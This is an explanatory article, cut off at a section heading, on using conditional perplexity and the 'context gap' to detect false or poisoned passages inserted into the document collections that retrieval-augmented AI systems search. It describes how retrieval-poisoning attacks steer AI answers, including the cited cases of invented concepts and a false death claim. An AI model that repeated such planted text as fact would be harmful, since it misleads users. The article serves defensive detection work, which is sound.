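# Conditional perplexity as a test of how well new text fits established facts

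## What perplexity measures and why anyone would check inserted text with it

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better predictions. Researchers mostly use it to compare models on the same text, but it can also show which of several texts a single model predicts badly. Conditional perplexity is a variant for this second use. The model processes a set of trusted facts and then a new text, and only the new text counts towards the score. Text that agrees with the facts tends to score lower than text that contradicts them, so the measure might help detect false or hostile passages in the document collections that AI systems search.

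### Tokens, surprisal and plain perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are usually common words or pieces of rarer ones, so an unusual surname may take up several. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, use the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue" or "clear" and very unlikely to be "refrigerator".

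Scoring an existing text doesn't require the model to write anything. One feeds it the text and notes, at each position, the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The surprisal of that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. A token with probability 1 has surprisal 0, a token with probability one half has 0.69, and a token with probability one in a hundred has 4.61. ("Surprise" is only a figure of speech for low probability.) Plain perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, with nothing placed in front of the text:

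perplexity = exp( (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N )

Here s₁ is the surprisal of the first token, s₂ is that of the second, and N is the number of tokens. Total surprisal grows with a text's length, so without dividing by N, a long text would nearly always look worse than a short one.

Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy language with three words, red, green and blue, and the text "red red red red blue". If a model gives each colour a probability of 1/3 at every step, every token has a surprisal of 1.10, so the average is also 1.10 and the perplexity is 3. A second model gives red 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each, so each red has a surprisal of 0.223 and the blue has 2.303. The total is 3.195, the average 0.639 and the perplexity 1.89. A perplexity of 3 is equivalent to a choice among three equally likely words at every step, and 1.89 to a choice among fewer than two. Magerman (1994), in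 *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*, described perplexity in this way, as a measure of "the average number of possible choices".

That reading needs an adjustment for texts the model predicts badly. If the second model is given "green green green green blue", it assigns every token a probability of 0.1, so the perplexity is 10 even though the language has only three words. A perplexity of 10 means the text was as hard to predict as a series of picks from ten equally likely options. Perplexities in the hundreds, which are common for odd sentences, can be read the same way.

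Perplexity depends on both the text and the scorer, the language model that supplies the probabilities. Different scorers will give the same sentence different perplexities, and Jurafsky and Martin add that two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. A statement that a passage "has a perplexity of 40" is therefore of little use unless it names the scorer.

### How added text reaches an answer

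A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which excludes last week's events and a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around this by fetching documents when a question is asked. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the basic method in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and it has three steps. First, a search component called the retriever picks the passages most relevant to the question from a document collection, the retrieval corpus. The software then combines those passages and the question into a prompt, and a language model writes an answer from it. For example, if a user asks when *The Magic Flute* premiered, the system fetches passages about the opera, finds the year 1791 in one of them and gives it as the answer, perhaps with a citation.

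In the last step, the model predicts its next token from text that includes the retrieved passages. A passage that contains a particular year, such as "1791", makes that year a more probable answer. The basic method doesn't check which passage is right, and Jurafsky and Martin note that some retrieved passages may be irrelevant or wrong. So anyone who can add text to the corpus has some influence over the answers, if the retriever returns that text.

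An inserted passage is text that someone other than the legitimate authors has added to a document or a corpus. It is a poisoned passage if that person meant it to change the system's answers. These definitions fit a hospital's guidelines or a company handbook well, since everyone knows who the legitimate authors are. They fit the open web, which AI search tools use as their corpus, less well because anyone may publish there.

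Recent cases on the web show how little access this can take. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported on researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, though they did not pick up most of the researchers' other topics. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), coordinated posters once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes a case that involved no break-in or campaign, in which a real company's fictional website and a search engine's unreliable AI answers persuaded him for a while that he had missed something major in his own reporting.

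Some RAG systems build a knowledge graph from their documents, a network whose nodes are things (people, places, drugs, operas) and whose links are relations between them. The software extracts triples from the corpus, such as "*The Magic Flute* – premiered in – 1791", and joins triples that mention the same thing. It then divides the network into clusters of related material. When a question arrives, it searches for the relevant clusters and passes them to the language model. A new passage therefore reaches the answer only after the software has broken it into triples and attached them to the existing graph. This makes the question of fit fairly concrete, because the new triples can be compared with earlier ones about the same things.

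### Flagging the odd ones, and grading the flags

The simplest check on a corpus is to compute the plain perplexity of every passage and flag those with the highest. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) states the underlying assumption that low perplexity indicates good writing, and that good writing is more likely to be benign. Testing this check requires passages already known to be benign or not, and a way to count its mistakes.

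In an example set of ten passages, the five good ones have perplexities of 6, 8, 9, 14 and 30, and the five poisoned ones have perplexities of 12, 18, 21, 25 and 40. A detector flags every passage with a perplexity above a chosen threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of good passages that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of poisoned passages that it doesn't flag.

| Threshold | Good passages flagged | False-positive rate | Poisoned passages let through | Miss rate |
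|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14, 30 | 40% | none | 0% |
| 15 | 30 | 20% | 12 | 20% |
| 35 | none | 0% | 12, 18, 21, 25 | 80% |

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. To judge the score without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad text scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. The example has 25 possible pairs of one poisoned passage and one good one. The poisoned passage at 12 scores higher than three of the good ones, those at 18, 21 and 25 score higher than four each, and the one at 40 scores higher than all five. The poisoned passage therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, an AUC of 0.80. Perfect separation would give an AUC of 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

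Plain perplexity has a mixed record by these standards. It looked promising where the hostile text was gibberish. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) examined documents meant to stop a RAG system from answering, and with the language model Llama-2-7B as scorer they averaged a perplexity of 290.64, against 15.93 for clean documents. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) had no such luck with inserted texts of normal fluency, whose perplexities were not reliably higher than those of clean texts. (It credits the calculation to cl100k_base, which is a tokenizer and supplies no probabilities, so the details deserve some caution.)

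In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), hostile passages had an average perplexity of 12.2 and clean ones 29.0, the opposite of the order a perplexity filter relies on. The AUC was 0.548. The scorer was again Llama-2-7B, and the questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries that *Machine Against the RAG* had also used. The clean average is a poor guide to the typical clean passage because the standard deviation was 101.1. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so some clean passages must have had enormous scores. On a second set of questions, the averages were almost the same, at 13.1 for hostile passages and 13.3 for clean ones, but the AUC was 0.760. AUC is the better measure here because it depends only on which passage of a pair ranks higher, so it can pick up a difference that the averages hide.

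### Reading the facts first

One problem with plain perplexity is that it scores each text without its context. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), which is about recognising machine-written text, calls this "the capybara problem". If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the reply will contain a very odd pairing of words. The reply has high perplexity when scored on its own, but may be quite predictable when the request is included. A retrieval corpus contains a lot of harmless text that is similarly surprising out of context, such as part numbers, rare diseases, and minutes of meetings about matters known only within an organisation.

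Even very simple language models predict text much better when they use the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin report three models trained on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored the preceding words had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the single preceding word had 170, and the one that used two had 109. Modern language models can use thousands of preceding tokens, so a tester can put a whole set of established facts before the text under test.

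A model given the facts should assign a higher probability to a restatement of them than to a contradiction. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the word that follows "5G communication transmits". A model given truthful text would assign "information" a probability of about 0.7 and "COVID-19" about 0.0002, which correspond to surprisals of 0.36 and 8.52 nats.

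A language model can give a false sentence higher perplexity than a true one even when no facts precede it. In *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) gave the small language model GPT-2 two sentences that differ in one word. "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 96.74, and the version with "helps" in place of "prevents" had 201.10. GPT-2 had presumably learned enough about hygiene in training, or at least about which words go together. But training can't be relied on to cover a hospital's own dosing rules or anything that happened after it ended. The Hong Kong group, which wrote both papers, supplied outside evidence because GPT-2 came out before COVID-19 existed.

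In 2020 they did so by training the model a little further on the evidence. In 2021 they placed the evidence directly before the claim, counted only the claim's tokens, and named the result "evidence-conditioned perplexity". *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on RAG systems with knowledge graphs, calls this quantity "conditional perplexity" and uses it to measure how uncertain newly introduced events are given the established facts. The paper studies attacks, but a defender can compute the same number.

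According to the 2020 paper, true claims should score low partly because they share words and synonyms with the evidence. The weakness in this reasoning is that a contradiction can share nearly all of those words too. The two hand-washing sentences differ only in one verb, so a scorer that responds mainly to shared vocabulary would give them nearly the same score.

### Fluent, consistent, true, harmless

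Even a scorer that handled contradiction perfectly would measure only how well text fits the facts it was given, so a low score does not establish that a claim is true. In their 2020 study, Lee and colleagues labelled as true the statement that "there is no vaccine and no specific antiviral medicine" for COVID-19, which is now out of date. Its perplexity was 8.4, compared with 178.2 for the claim that 5G helps the disease spread.

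The sentence reads as fluent, grammatical English in any year, and it is consistent with the given facts as long as those facts are the research literature of spring 2020. It stopped being true when vaccines arrived at the end of that year, but the same scorer would still give it 8.4 on the same evidence, because the score depends only on the scorer, the evidence and the sentence. "There is a vaccine to prevent COVID-19" is just as fluent and is now true, but it contradicts the 2020 evidence, so a working detector should flag it.

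The original sentence can now do harm too. It does no damage in an archive of pandemic news, but in the corpus behind a clinic's chatbot it could put a patient off a vaccination. Whether a passage does harm depends on who asks the question and what they do with the answer. Even a true passage sometimes does harm by crowding out the one the reader needed. The scorer has no information about these factors.

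## Computing the score step by step

Let X be the established facts, Y the new text and |Y| the number of tokens in Y. The conditional perplexity of Y given X is

PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

where p(Y | X) is the probability the scorer gives to the whole of Y as a continuation of X. A language model supplies probabilities one token at a time, so this has to be built up as a product: the probability of Y's first token after X, times the probability of its second token after X and the first, and so on. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each term of the sum is minus a surprisal. With n for |Y|,

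ln p(Y | X) = −(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n)

Raising p(Y | X) to the power −1/n multiplies its logarithm by −1/n, which leaves the average surprisal. Undoing the logarithm then gives

PPL(Y | X) = exp( (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n )

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same identity for plain perplexity. Software uses the exponential form because the product gets too small to store. For example, a text of 400 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has probability 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number rounds to zero.

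The sum covers Y's tokens only, although the facts' tokens affect every probability in it.

Suppose one established fact is that *The Magic Flute* premiered in 1791, and the new text is "It premiered in 1791". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability after the facts | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| premiered | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| in | 0.5 | 0.69 |
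| 1791 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 1891, in place of 1791 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

With the right year, the surprisals add up to 4.16, the average is 1.04 and the conditional perplexity is 2.83. With the wrong year, the total is 9.68, the average is 2.42 and the conditional perplexity is 11.25. If a tester had mistakenly included the facts in the average, and they were 400 tokens long, the wrong year would have raised the score by only 1.4%.

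### Gathering the facts

The first step is to retrieve trusted passages relevant to the new text. These should come from a part of the corpus that excludes the new text. Otherwise the retriever may return a copy of the text as evidence for itself, and its perplexity will be extremely low.

The number of retrieved passages can reverse the result. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, computed the perplexity of RAG answers given the retrieved passages and the question, and checked whether unsupported answers scored higher. With only the top passage, two combinations of model and question set had AUCs of 0.285 and 0.200, meaning that unsupported answers usually scored lower. With two passages, the AUCs for the same combinations rose to 0.754 and 0.757. Ansari and Agrahari explain that the top passage sometimes lacked the decisive fact, and the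 model then filled the gap with something from its training that it also rated as probable.

The size of the reversal is uncertain because the mix of answers changed along with the evidence. In the worse pairing, 93 of the 100 answers were unsupported with one passage and 43 with two. The mechanism is still plausible, and it applies to inserted text too. If the retrieved facts don't mention the date of the premiere, they can't make a wrong date improbable. Retrieving more passages doesn't always help, since the extra ones can be distractors. A third and fourth passage helped in those two pairings, but in another the AUC rose from 0.634 to 0.663 and then fell to 0.620.

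### Choosing a scorer

The scorer must return a probability for each token of a text it is given, not just of text it generates. A model running on the tester's own machine can do this, but some commercial services don't expose token probabilities. For those services, *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) offers a fallback that compares how prominent each token is in a passage with how common it is in Wikipedia. That comparison doesn't use the established facts, so it can't replace conditional perplexity.

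The scorer need not be the model that answers users' questions. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, points out that a separate scorer can check a hosted model whose internals are inaccessible. Screening a corpus is even easier, because the text exists before any model answers from it.

The evidence favours starting with a small model. Lee and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.56 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using 50 labelled examples to set the threshold. Accuracy rose with size from 67.5% to 73.7% on claims based on Wikipedia and from 74.7% to 78.2% on scientific claims about COVID-19, but fell from 73.6% to 72.8% on social and political claims about the pandemic. With newer models, the gains mostly level off. Bouke used three Qwen2.5 models to score sentences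 given their full context, and the AUC of conditional perplexity was 0.602 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.663 at 7 billion and 0.657 at 14 billion.

Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) found in *ConSens* that larger scoring models did worse in one of three experiments. Their score compares an answer's perplexity with and without its context. In that experiment, which used several retrieved documents, the score's AUC fell from 0.88 with a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.82 with a 70-billion one. They had chosen the small model because earlier evidence showed that small models rely more on the supplied context, while large ones draw more on what they learned in training. That would explain the drop, though the other two experiments showed no clear trend. A sensible choice is the smallest model that uses the facts, which a tester can check with a few known contradictions from the same subject.

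### Joining facts and new text

The simplest choice is to put nothing between the established facts and the new text, as Lee and colleagues did. Vankov and colleagues use a short template that introduces the context, asks the user's question and ends with "Answer:". Such a template makes clear what sort of text comes next, so less of the surprisal comes from the switch between documents. However, its wording can also affect the score.

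In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by averaging. They compared pairs of prompts, one correct and one incorrect, and counted how often the correct one had the lower perplexity. They tested each pair in four wordings and with the prompt's two sentences in both orders. In a control task built from nonsense words, the models did well when the sentence made entirely of nonsense came first and badly when it came second. Averaging over eight versions takes eight times the computing, so a single fixed template is more practical for a large corpus.

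The order of the facts probably matters too. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argues that perplexity may mainly reflect how well a model handles nearby text, with distant text contributing little. If so, the most relevant fact should come last, right before the new text.

Every scorer has a length limit, and software may cut the input to fit without any warning. This removes facts if it cuts from the front, or the text being tested if it cuts from the back. Bouke capped contexts at 1,800 tokens and answers at 256, then measured how much remained. On RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers with human annotations, 99.9% of the context remained on average. On RAGBench, which has longer documents, the average was still 94.9%, but the worst case kept only 11.7% of its context, and 72 of the unsupported passages fell entirely outside the scored window.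 Some texts can be scored on almost no evidence even when the average is high, so it's worth recording the share retained for each text.

### One pass and some bookkeeping

The scorer processes the joined text in a single pass. At each position it outputs probabilities for the *next* token, so the probability of Y's first token is in the output at the last token of the facts or template. An off-by-one error here pairs every token with the wrong prediction but still produces a number that looks like a perplexity.

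The first token is harder to score in plain perplexity because no text precedes it. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, solved this for GPT-2 by placing a special start marker before the text and leaving the marker out of the score. Comparing a text's plain and conditional perplexity is fair only if both cover the same tokens, including the first.

The new text should also be split into the same tokens whatever context precedes it. If the software tokenises the facts and new text as one string, a token may straddle the boundary, and the number of tokens in the new text can then vary with the context. Bouke avoided this by using one tokenisation of the answer under every context.

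The last step is to discard the facts' surprisals, average the new text's and take the exponential. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the penalty on long texts, but it can overcorrect. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular verbs that the tokenizer split in two with plural forms that stayed whole. After early training, the singular verbs always had the higher average log-probability, whichever form was grammatical. The second piece of a word is often easy to predict from the first, which lowers the average surprisal. A new text full of long technical names may therefore look a little more predictable than it should.

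### Masked models and pseudo-perplexity

The steps so far assume a model that predicts each token from the ones before it, as GPT-2 does. Masked language models such as BERT learn to fill in a hidden token from the text on both sides, so they give no direct probability for a sequence. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang et al., 2019) defines a substitute called pseudo-perplexity. The tester hides the first token, records the probability the model gives it from all the rest, restores it, and repeats this for every token. The pseudo-perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. For a conditional version, the tester hides only the new text's tokens and keeps the facts visible throughout.

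This method needs a separate copy of the input for every token, so a 200-token passage requires 200 copies where GPT-2 would need one pass. It also has a bias, which Kauf and Ivanova demonstrated with the word "souvenir". BERT's tokenizer splits it into "so", "uven" and "ir", and BERT can easily predict "so" from the last two pieces. The whole word then gets a high probability even where it doesn't fit. They correct this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. The bias matters for fact-checking because a wrong surname or drug name is the sort of word a tokenizer splits.

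Salazar and colleagues found that BERT, a masked model, beat GPT-2 models of similar size at picking the best transcript of recorded speech. For checking claims against evidence, however, Lee and colleagues mostly got better results from GPT-2. On the Wikipedia-based claims, BERT's accuracy was 57.4%, about ten points below the smallest GPT-2's. Lee and colleagues used the original pseudo-perplexity, so part of BERT's deficit may come from the bias that Kauf and Ivanova later corrected. Masked models also need more computing, so there is little reason to choose one for this job.

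### One wrong date in a longer text

Suppose the four-token sentence about *The Magic Flute* is part of a passage with twelve other tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. The passage has a conditional perplexity of 2.18 with the right year and 3.08 with the wrong one. The wrong year is as improbable as before, but the gap between the scores has shrunk from 8.42 to 0.90.

Lowering one token's probability from 0.25 to 0.001, a factor of 250, adds ln 250, or 5.52, to the total surprisal. In a text of n tokens, this multiplies the perplexity by 250^(1/n), so the effect shrinks as the text gets longer.

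| Tokens in the new text | Right year | Wrong year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.83 | 11.25 | 3.98 |
| 16 | 2.18 | 3.08 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 2.03 | 2.14 | 1.06 |

Harmless passages vary too much in perplexity for a ratio of 1.41 to be enough to identify a false one. Suppose the 16-token passage with the right year has an unexpected surname as one of its other twelve tokens, with a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.5. That token is also 250 times less probable, so this true passage scores 3.08, the same as the false one about the premiere.

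Averaging dilutes the effect of context in real text in much the same way. Fang and colleagues took long government reports and compared each token's probability given all the preceding text with its probability given only a short stretch of it, such as 64 tokens. Fewer than 10% of tokens became at least 7.4 times as probable with the full text. Most tokens depend on grammar and the last few words, so an average over all tokens mainly measures how well these predict the text.

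### Ways to stop the averaging from hiding it

The most natural remedy is to score each sentence separately and judge a passage by its worst one. This requires no further passes, because the token surprisals already exist. Bouke assigns each token to the sentence in which its first character falls, then averages within sentences. But averages over fewer tokens are noisier. If token surprisals varied independently, an average over a quarter as many tokens would have twice the spread. A passage with many sentences is also more likely to contain one that scores badly for harmless reasons.

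Each sentence can be scored after the facts alone, or after the facts and the earlier sentences of the new text. The single pass includes the earlier sentences, which can hide a repeated error, because a second "1891" is much less surprising than the first. Scoring each sentence after the facts alone avoids this, but it needs one pass per sentence and leaves pronouns such as "it" with nothing to refer to.

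One can go further and use only the largest surprisal. *HD-NDEs* (2025), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, includes this maximum as a baseline beside the average. Adding tokens can't lower the maximum, but a single odd token can raise it enough to trigger an alarm. If each harmless token had a 1% chance of doing so, again assuming independence, a 16-token text would have a 15% chance of a false alarm and a 300-token text a 95% chance.

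The maximum can also miss part of the signal. Prins and colleagues measured how much of the perplexity difference between two nearly identical sentences came from the words that made one of them wrong. Those words contributed more than the others but never accounted for the whole difference, and in some tasks they accounted for at most half. Part of the rest came from the full stop at the end.

Vankov and colleagues keep the average but restrict it to words likely to carry facts. They drop pronouns, determiners, conjunctions and punctuation, along with any word that appears in the question. In their example, the answer "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist" is reduced to "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist". "Biochemist" has a perplexity of 264 after a sentence about Baker's work on proteins, and 234,191 after one that calls him a footballer. The perplexity of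 "biologist" barely changes, at 1.72 and 1.63, because the word is easy to predict after "computational" whatever Baker's profession, so even a content word can dilute the score. The filter also needs a word list for each language, and a list that removed "not" or "before" would discard words that some contradictions depend on.

*ConSens* also differs from the standard formula by averaging the tokens' perplexities, which are the reciprocals of their probabilities, instead of their surprisals. Averaging perplexities lets one very improbable token dominate the result. For the three words about Baker, the standard formula gives about 51 after the protein sentence and 2,870 after the footballer sentence, while averaging perplexities gives about 186 and 98,600. Both averages are called "perplexity", so anyone comparing published values needs to check which one was used.

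The table shows the remedies applied to the invented 16-token passage, assuming it has four sentences of four tokens each and six content words in total, including "premiered", the year and the surname.

| Score | Right year | Wrong year | Right year, unexpected surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 2.18 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Highest perplexity of any sentence | 2.83 | 11.25 | 7.95 |
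| Largest surprisal of any token | 1.39 | 6.91 | 6.21 |
| Perplexity of content words only | 2.52 | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| Average of token perplexities | 2.25 | 64.5 | 33.4 |

Every remedy makes both the wrong year and the surname stand out more. None of them distinguishes a token that conflicts with the facts from one that is merely rare. That requires comparing the text's scores with and without the facts. Fang and colleagues use such a comparison to pick out tokens that depend on distant text, but they keep the tokens that the longer context makes more probable. Their selection would therefore discard a contradicted date, which becomes less probable.

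For short texts, the plain average may be enough. Ansari and Agrahari also tried the average and the lowest token probability on their controlled test answers, and neither clearly beat perplexity in any of eight pairings of model and question set. But the supported answers in that test averaged roughly 25 to 31 words, and a document in a retrieval corpus may be a hundred times as long. For anything longer than a few sentences, sentence scores are the best starting point, since they limit the dilution without making the result depend on a single token.

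### Why one threshold does not fit all

The simplest obstacle to using one threshold across scorers is that their tokenizers differ. Suppose two scorers assign a sentence the same probability, with a total surprisal of 20 nats, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 14. The perplexities are 7.39 and 4.17, so a threshold of 5 would flag the sentence with the first scorer and pass it with the second.

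Dividing by a quantity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer removes this discrepancy. *zip2zip* (2025), a paper on adaptive tokenizers, divides the total surprisal by the number of bytes, the units computers use to store text. If the sentence is 50 bytes long, both scorers now give it 1.49. But *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) notes that the language-modelling benchmark Paloma, which itself reports scores per byte, treats this as only a partial correction and favours a fixed vocabulary.

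Scorers also differ in their training and ability. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, used 32 models and found that some weak ones gave high perplexities to everything. They therefore standardised each model's scores by subtracting that model's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares several models' perplexities for the same answer, takes the mean and standard deviation from the words of the question, which are not suspected of being false. It leaves out up to the first five tokens, which often have unusually high perplexity. A tester could instead take the mean and standard deviation from trusted documents. Standardising puts two scorers on the same scale, but they may still give high perplexities to different passages.

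Even with a single scorer, baseline perplexity varies by subject. An accurate pharmacology text with an average surprisal of 3 has a perplexity of 20.1, while the false sentence about *The Magic Flute* has one of 11.25. A threshold of 15 would flag the accurate text and pass the false one. Bouke reused one scoring method on three benchmarks without retraining, but had to reset its threshold for each. The number of retrieved passages, the template and the length limit also shift the scores, so a threshold is valid only for the exact set-up in which the tester chose it.

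## Separating the effect of the facts from ordinary fluency

A rare surname raises a passage's conditional perplexity even when the established facts have no bearing on it, so the test can flag a passage that fits the facts. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives a multiple-choice example in which a man wants to submerge himself in water and can use a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. Language models give "whirlpool bath", the only sensible option, a low probability because "bathtub", which isn't on the list, is a much more common term. Clichés lower perplexity regardless of the facts, so the test can also miss text that conflicts with them. In an example from *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a model trained on many instances of "green leaves" may give that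 phrase a high probability even when the document is about red maple leaves.

### Scoring the text twice

The remedy is to score the text once with the facts in front of it and once without them. The rarity of a surname affects both scores, so most of its effect cancels when one subtracts them. The context gap is the average rise in log-probability per token when the tester supplies the facts:

gap = ( ln p(Y | X) − ln p(Y) ) / |Y| = ln PPL(Y) − ln PPL(Y | X)

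The two forms are equal because the logarithm of a perplexity is an average surprisal. A gap of 0.69 means the facts halve the text's perplexity, and a gap of −0.69 means they double it.

Two versions of the invented 16-token passage about *The Magic Flute* had a conditional perplexity of 3.08, one with the wrong year and one with the right year but an unexpected surname. Suppose that without the facts the scorer gives "1791" and "1891" a probability of 0.01 each, and that every other token, including the surname, has the same probability with or without the facts.

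| Passage | Perplexity without the facts | Perplexity with the facts | Context gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right year | 2.67 | 2.18 | 0.20 |
| Wrong year | 2.67 | 3.08 | −0.14 |
| Right year, unexpected surname | 3.77 | 3.08 | 0.20 |

The surname raises both perplexities by the same factor and leaves the gap at 0.20, while the wrong year makes the gap negative. But the gap is still an average over tokens, so a single error affects it less in a longer passage. In a 100-token passage, the wrong year would give a gap of only −0.02, which is a reason to compute the gap for each sentence as well.

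### The link to mutual information

Multiplying the gap by the number of tokens gives the summed gap, ln p(Y | X) − ln p(Y). Information theory calls this quantity pointwise mutual information (PMI). It measures how much more probable two things are together than they would be if they were independent. To see this, replace p(Y | X) with p(X, Y) / p(X), where p(X, Y) is the probability of both:

ln p(Y | X) − ln p(Y) = ln [ p(X, Y) / ( p(X) p(Y) ) ] = ln p(X | Y) − ln p(X)

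Swapping X and Y doesn't change the middle expression. In the example, the facts make the passage with the right year 25 times as probable, so the passage should also make the facts 25 times as probable. The per-token gap isn't symmetric, because it divides by the length of Y alone.

This identity holds only roughly for real scorers. Exact symmetry would require a scorer to give "facts, then text" the same joint probability as "text, then facts", and nothing in its training enforces that. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) makes this point about pairs of words and sums the estimates from both directions, although either estimate alone gave very similar results.

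The choice of direction can matter a great deal for longer texts. In *LongLLMLingua*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) shortened long prompts by keeping only the documents relevant to a question. They ranked documents by the perplexity of the question given each document. When they instead used the perplexity of each document given the question, the average score on a set of long-document tasks fell from 48.3 to 30.6. They attribute the drop to the large amount of irrelevant material in documents, which is the dilution problem again.

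The symmetry of PMI suggests a further reason to score the question given the document. The question is the same for every document, so its plain probability is constant, and ranking by p(question | document) gives the same order as ranking by PMI. This removes the effect of each document's own fluency without a second pass to compute a plain probability. A tester who checks many new texts against one fixed set of facts could likewise score the facts after each text. If each text has its own retrieved facts, the facts' plain probability varies and the second pass is necessary.

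Jiang and colleagues also computed the gap for each token, calling it "contrastive perplexity", to decide which words of a document to keep. Tokens that became much more probable after the question clustered near the document with the answer, whereas plain perplexities showed no such pattern. Jiang and colleagues also derived that the gap is equivalent to conditional pointwise mutual information, so it had a theoretical basis before Vankov and colleagues used it in *ConSens*.

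### What the sign suggests

A positive gap suggests support. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, read it this way when checking a chatbot's replies against a document. But a shared topic or wording is enough to produce a positive gap. Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, used the context gap to compare correct and incorrect summaries of news articles. The language model BLOOM scored the correct summary higher in 72.4% of pairs when other models had written the incorrect one in their own words, but in only 9.6% when the incorrect one consisted of sentences copied from the article. A copied sentence can mislead if, for example, the summary omits the sentence that explains who "he" is. A large positive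 gap is therefore weak evidence of support when a text repeats its source nearly word for word.

A negative gap means that the facts made the text less probable, which suggests a conflict but doesn't show which side is wrong. *LLM Microscope* (2025) applies the summed gap to answers already known to be correct, so there a negative value counts against the context. Someone screening new text can count it against the text only because the facts are trusted. There is fairly little evidence that a negative gap indicates a conflict. Bouke flags sentences with a small gap but doesn't use the sign to distinguish contradictions from additions that the evidence doesn't support, leaving that to future work.

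A gap near zero is the hardest to interpret because it may mean either that the facts are irrelevant to the text or that the scorer already learned them in training. No probability can exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed ln PPL(Y), the text's average surprisal without the facts. If a scorer already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 after "The capital of France is", even perfect evidence can raise that token's log-probability by only about 0.05.

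Xie and colleagues give an example from a summary of an article about Tiger Woods: "The American completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta on Monday". They compared each key word's probability given the article with its probability given a version that hid the relevant parts. The article raised the probability of "Monday" by 0.63 and "Augusta" by 0.41, but "American" by only 0.03. The article doesn't give Woods's nationality, so the low value correctly reflects how little the article supports the word, but it isn't evidence that he isn't American.

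Prior knowledge can also hide contradictions. Suppose the scorer had already learned when *The Magic Flute* premiered, and gave "1791" a probability of 0.25 and "1891" a probability of 0.001 with or without the facts. Both gaps would be zero, even though the conditional perplexities would still be 2.18 and 3.08. Reporting the conditional perplexity alongside the gap is therefore useful. When the gap is near zero, a low conditional perplexity usually means that the scorer could predict the text without the facts. A high one could mean either that the facts are irrelevant or that the text contradicts something the scorer had already learned.

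How often this happens depends on how well known the subject is. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) put short statements in front of questions about real and invented people, places and other entities, covering 122 kinds of relation. They gave each statement a "persuasion score", the summed gap averaged over the model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities after the statement. For 95% to 100% of the open questions, depending on the model, statements that mentioned the entity in the question scored significantly higher than those that didn't. In the one model they studied closely, context had less influence on answers about entities that appeared often in the training data.

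So the gap should work best on a company's private files and recent events, and worst on famous facts. This fits Bouke's finding that the gap was weakest on short-answer questions, many of which a scorer can answer from memory.

### Choosing what "without the facts" means

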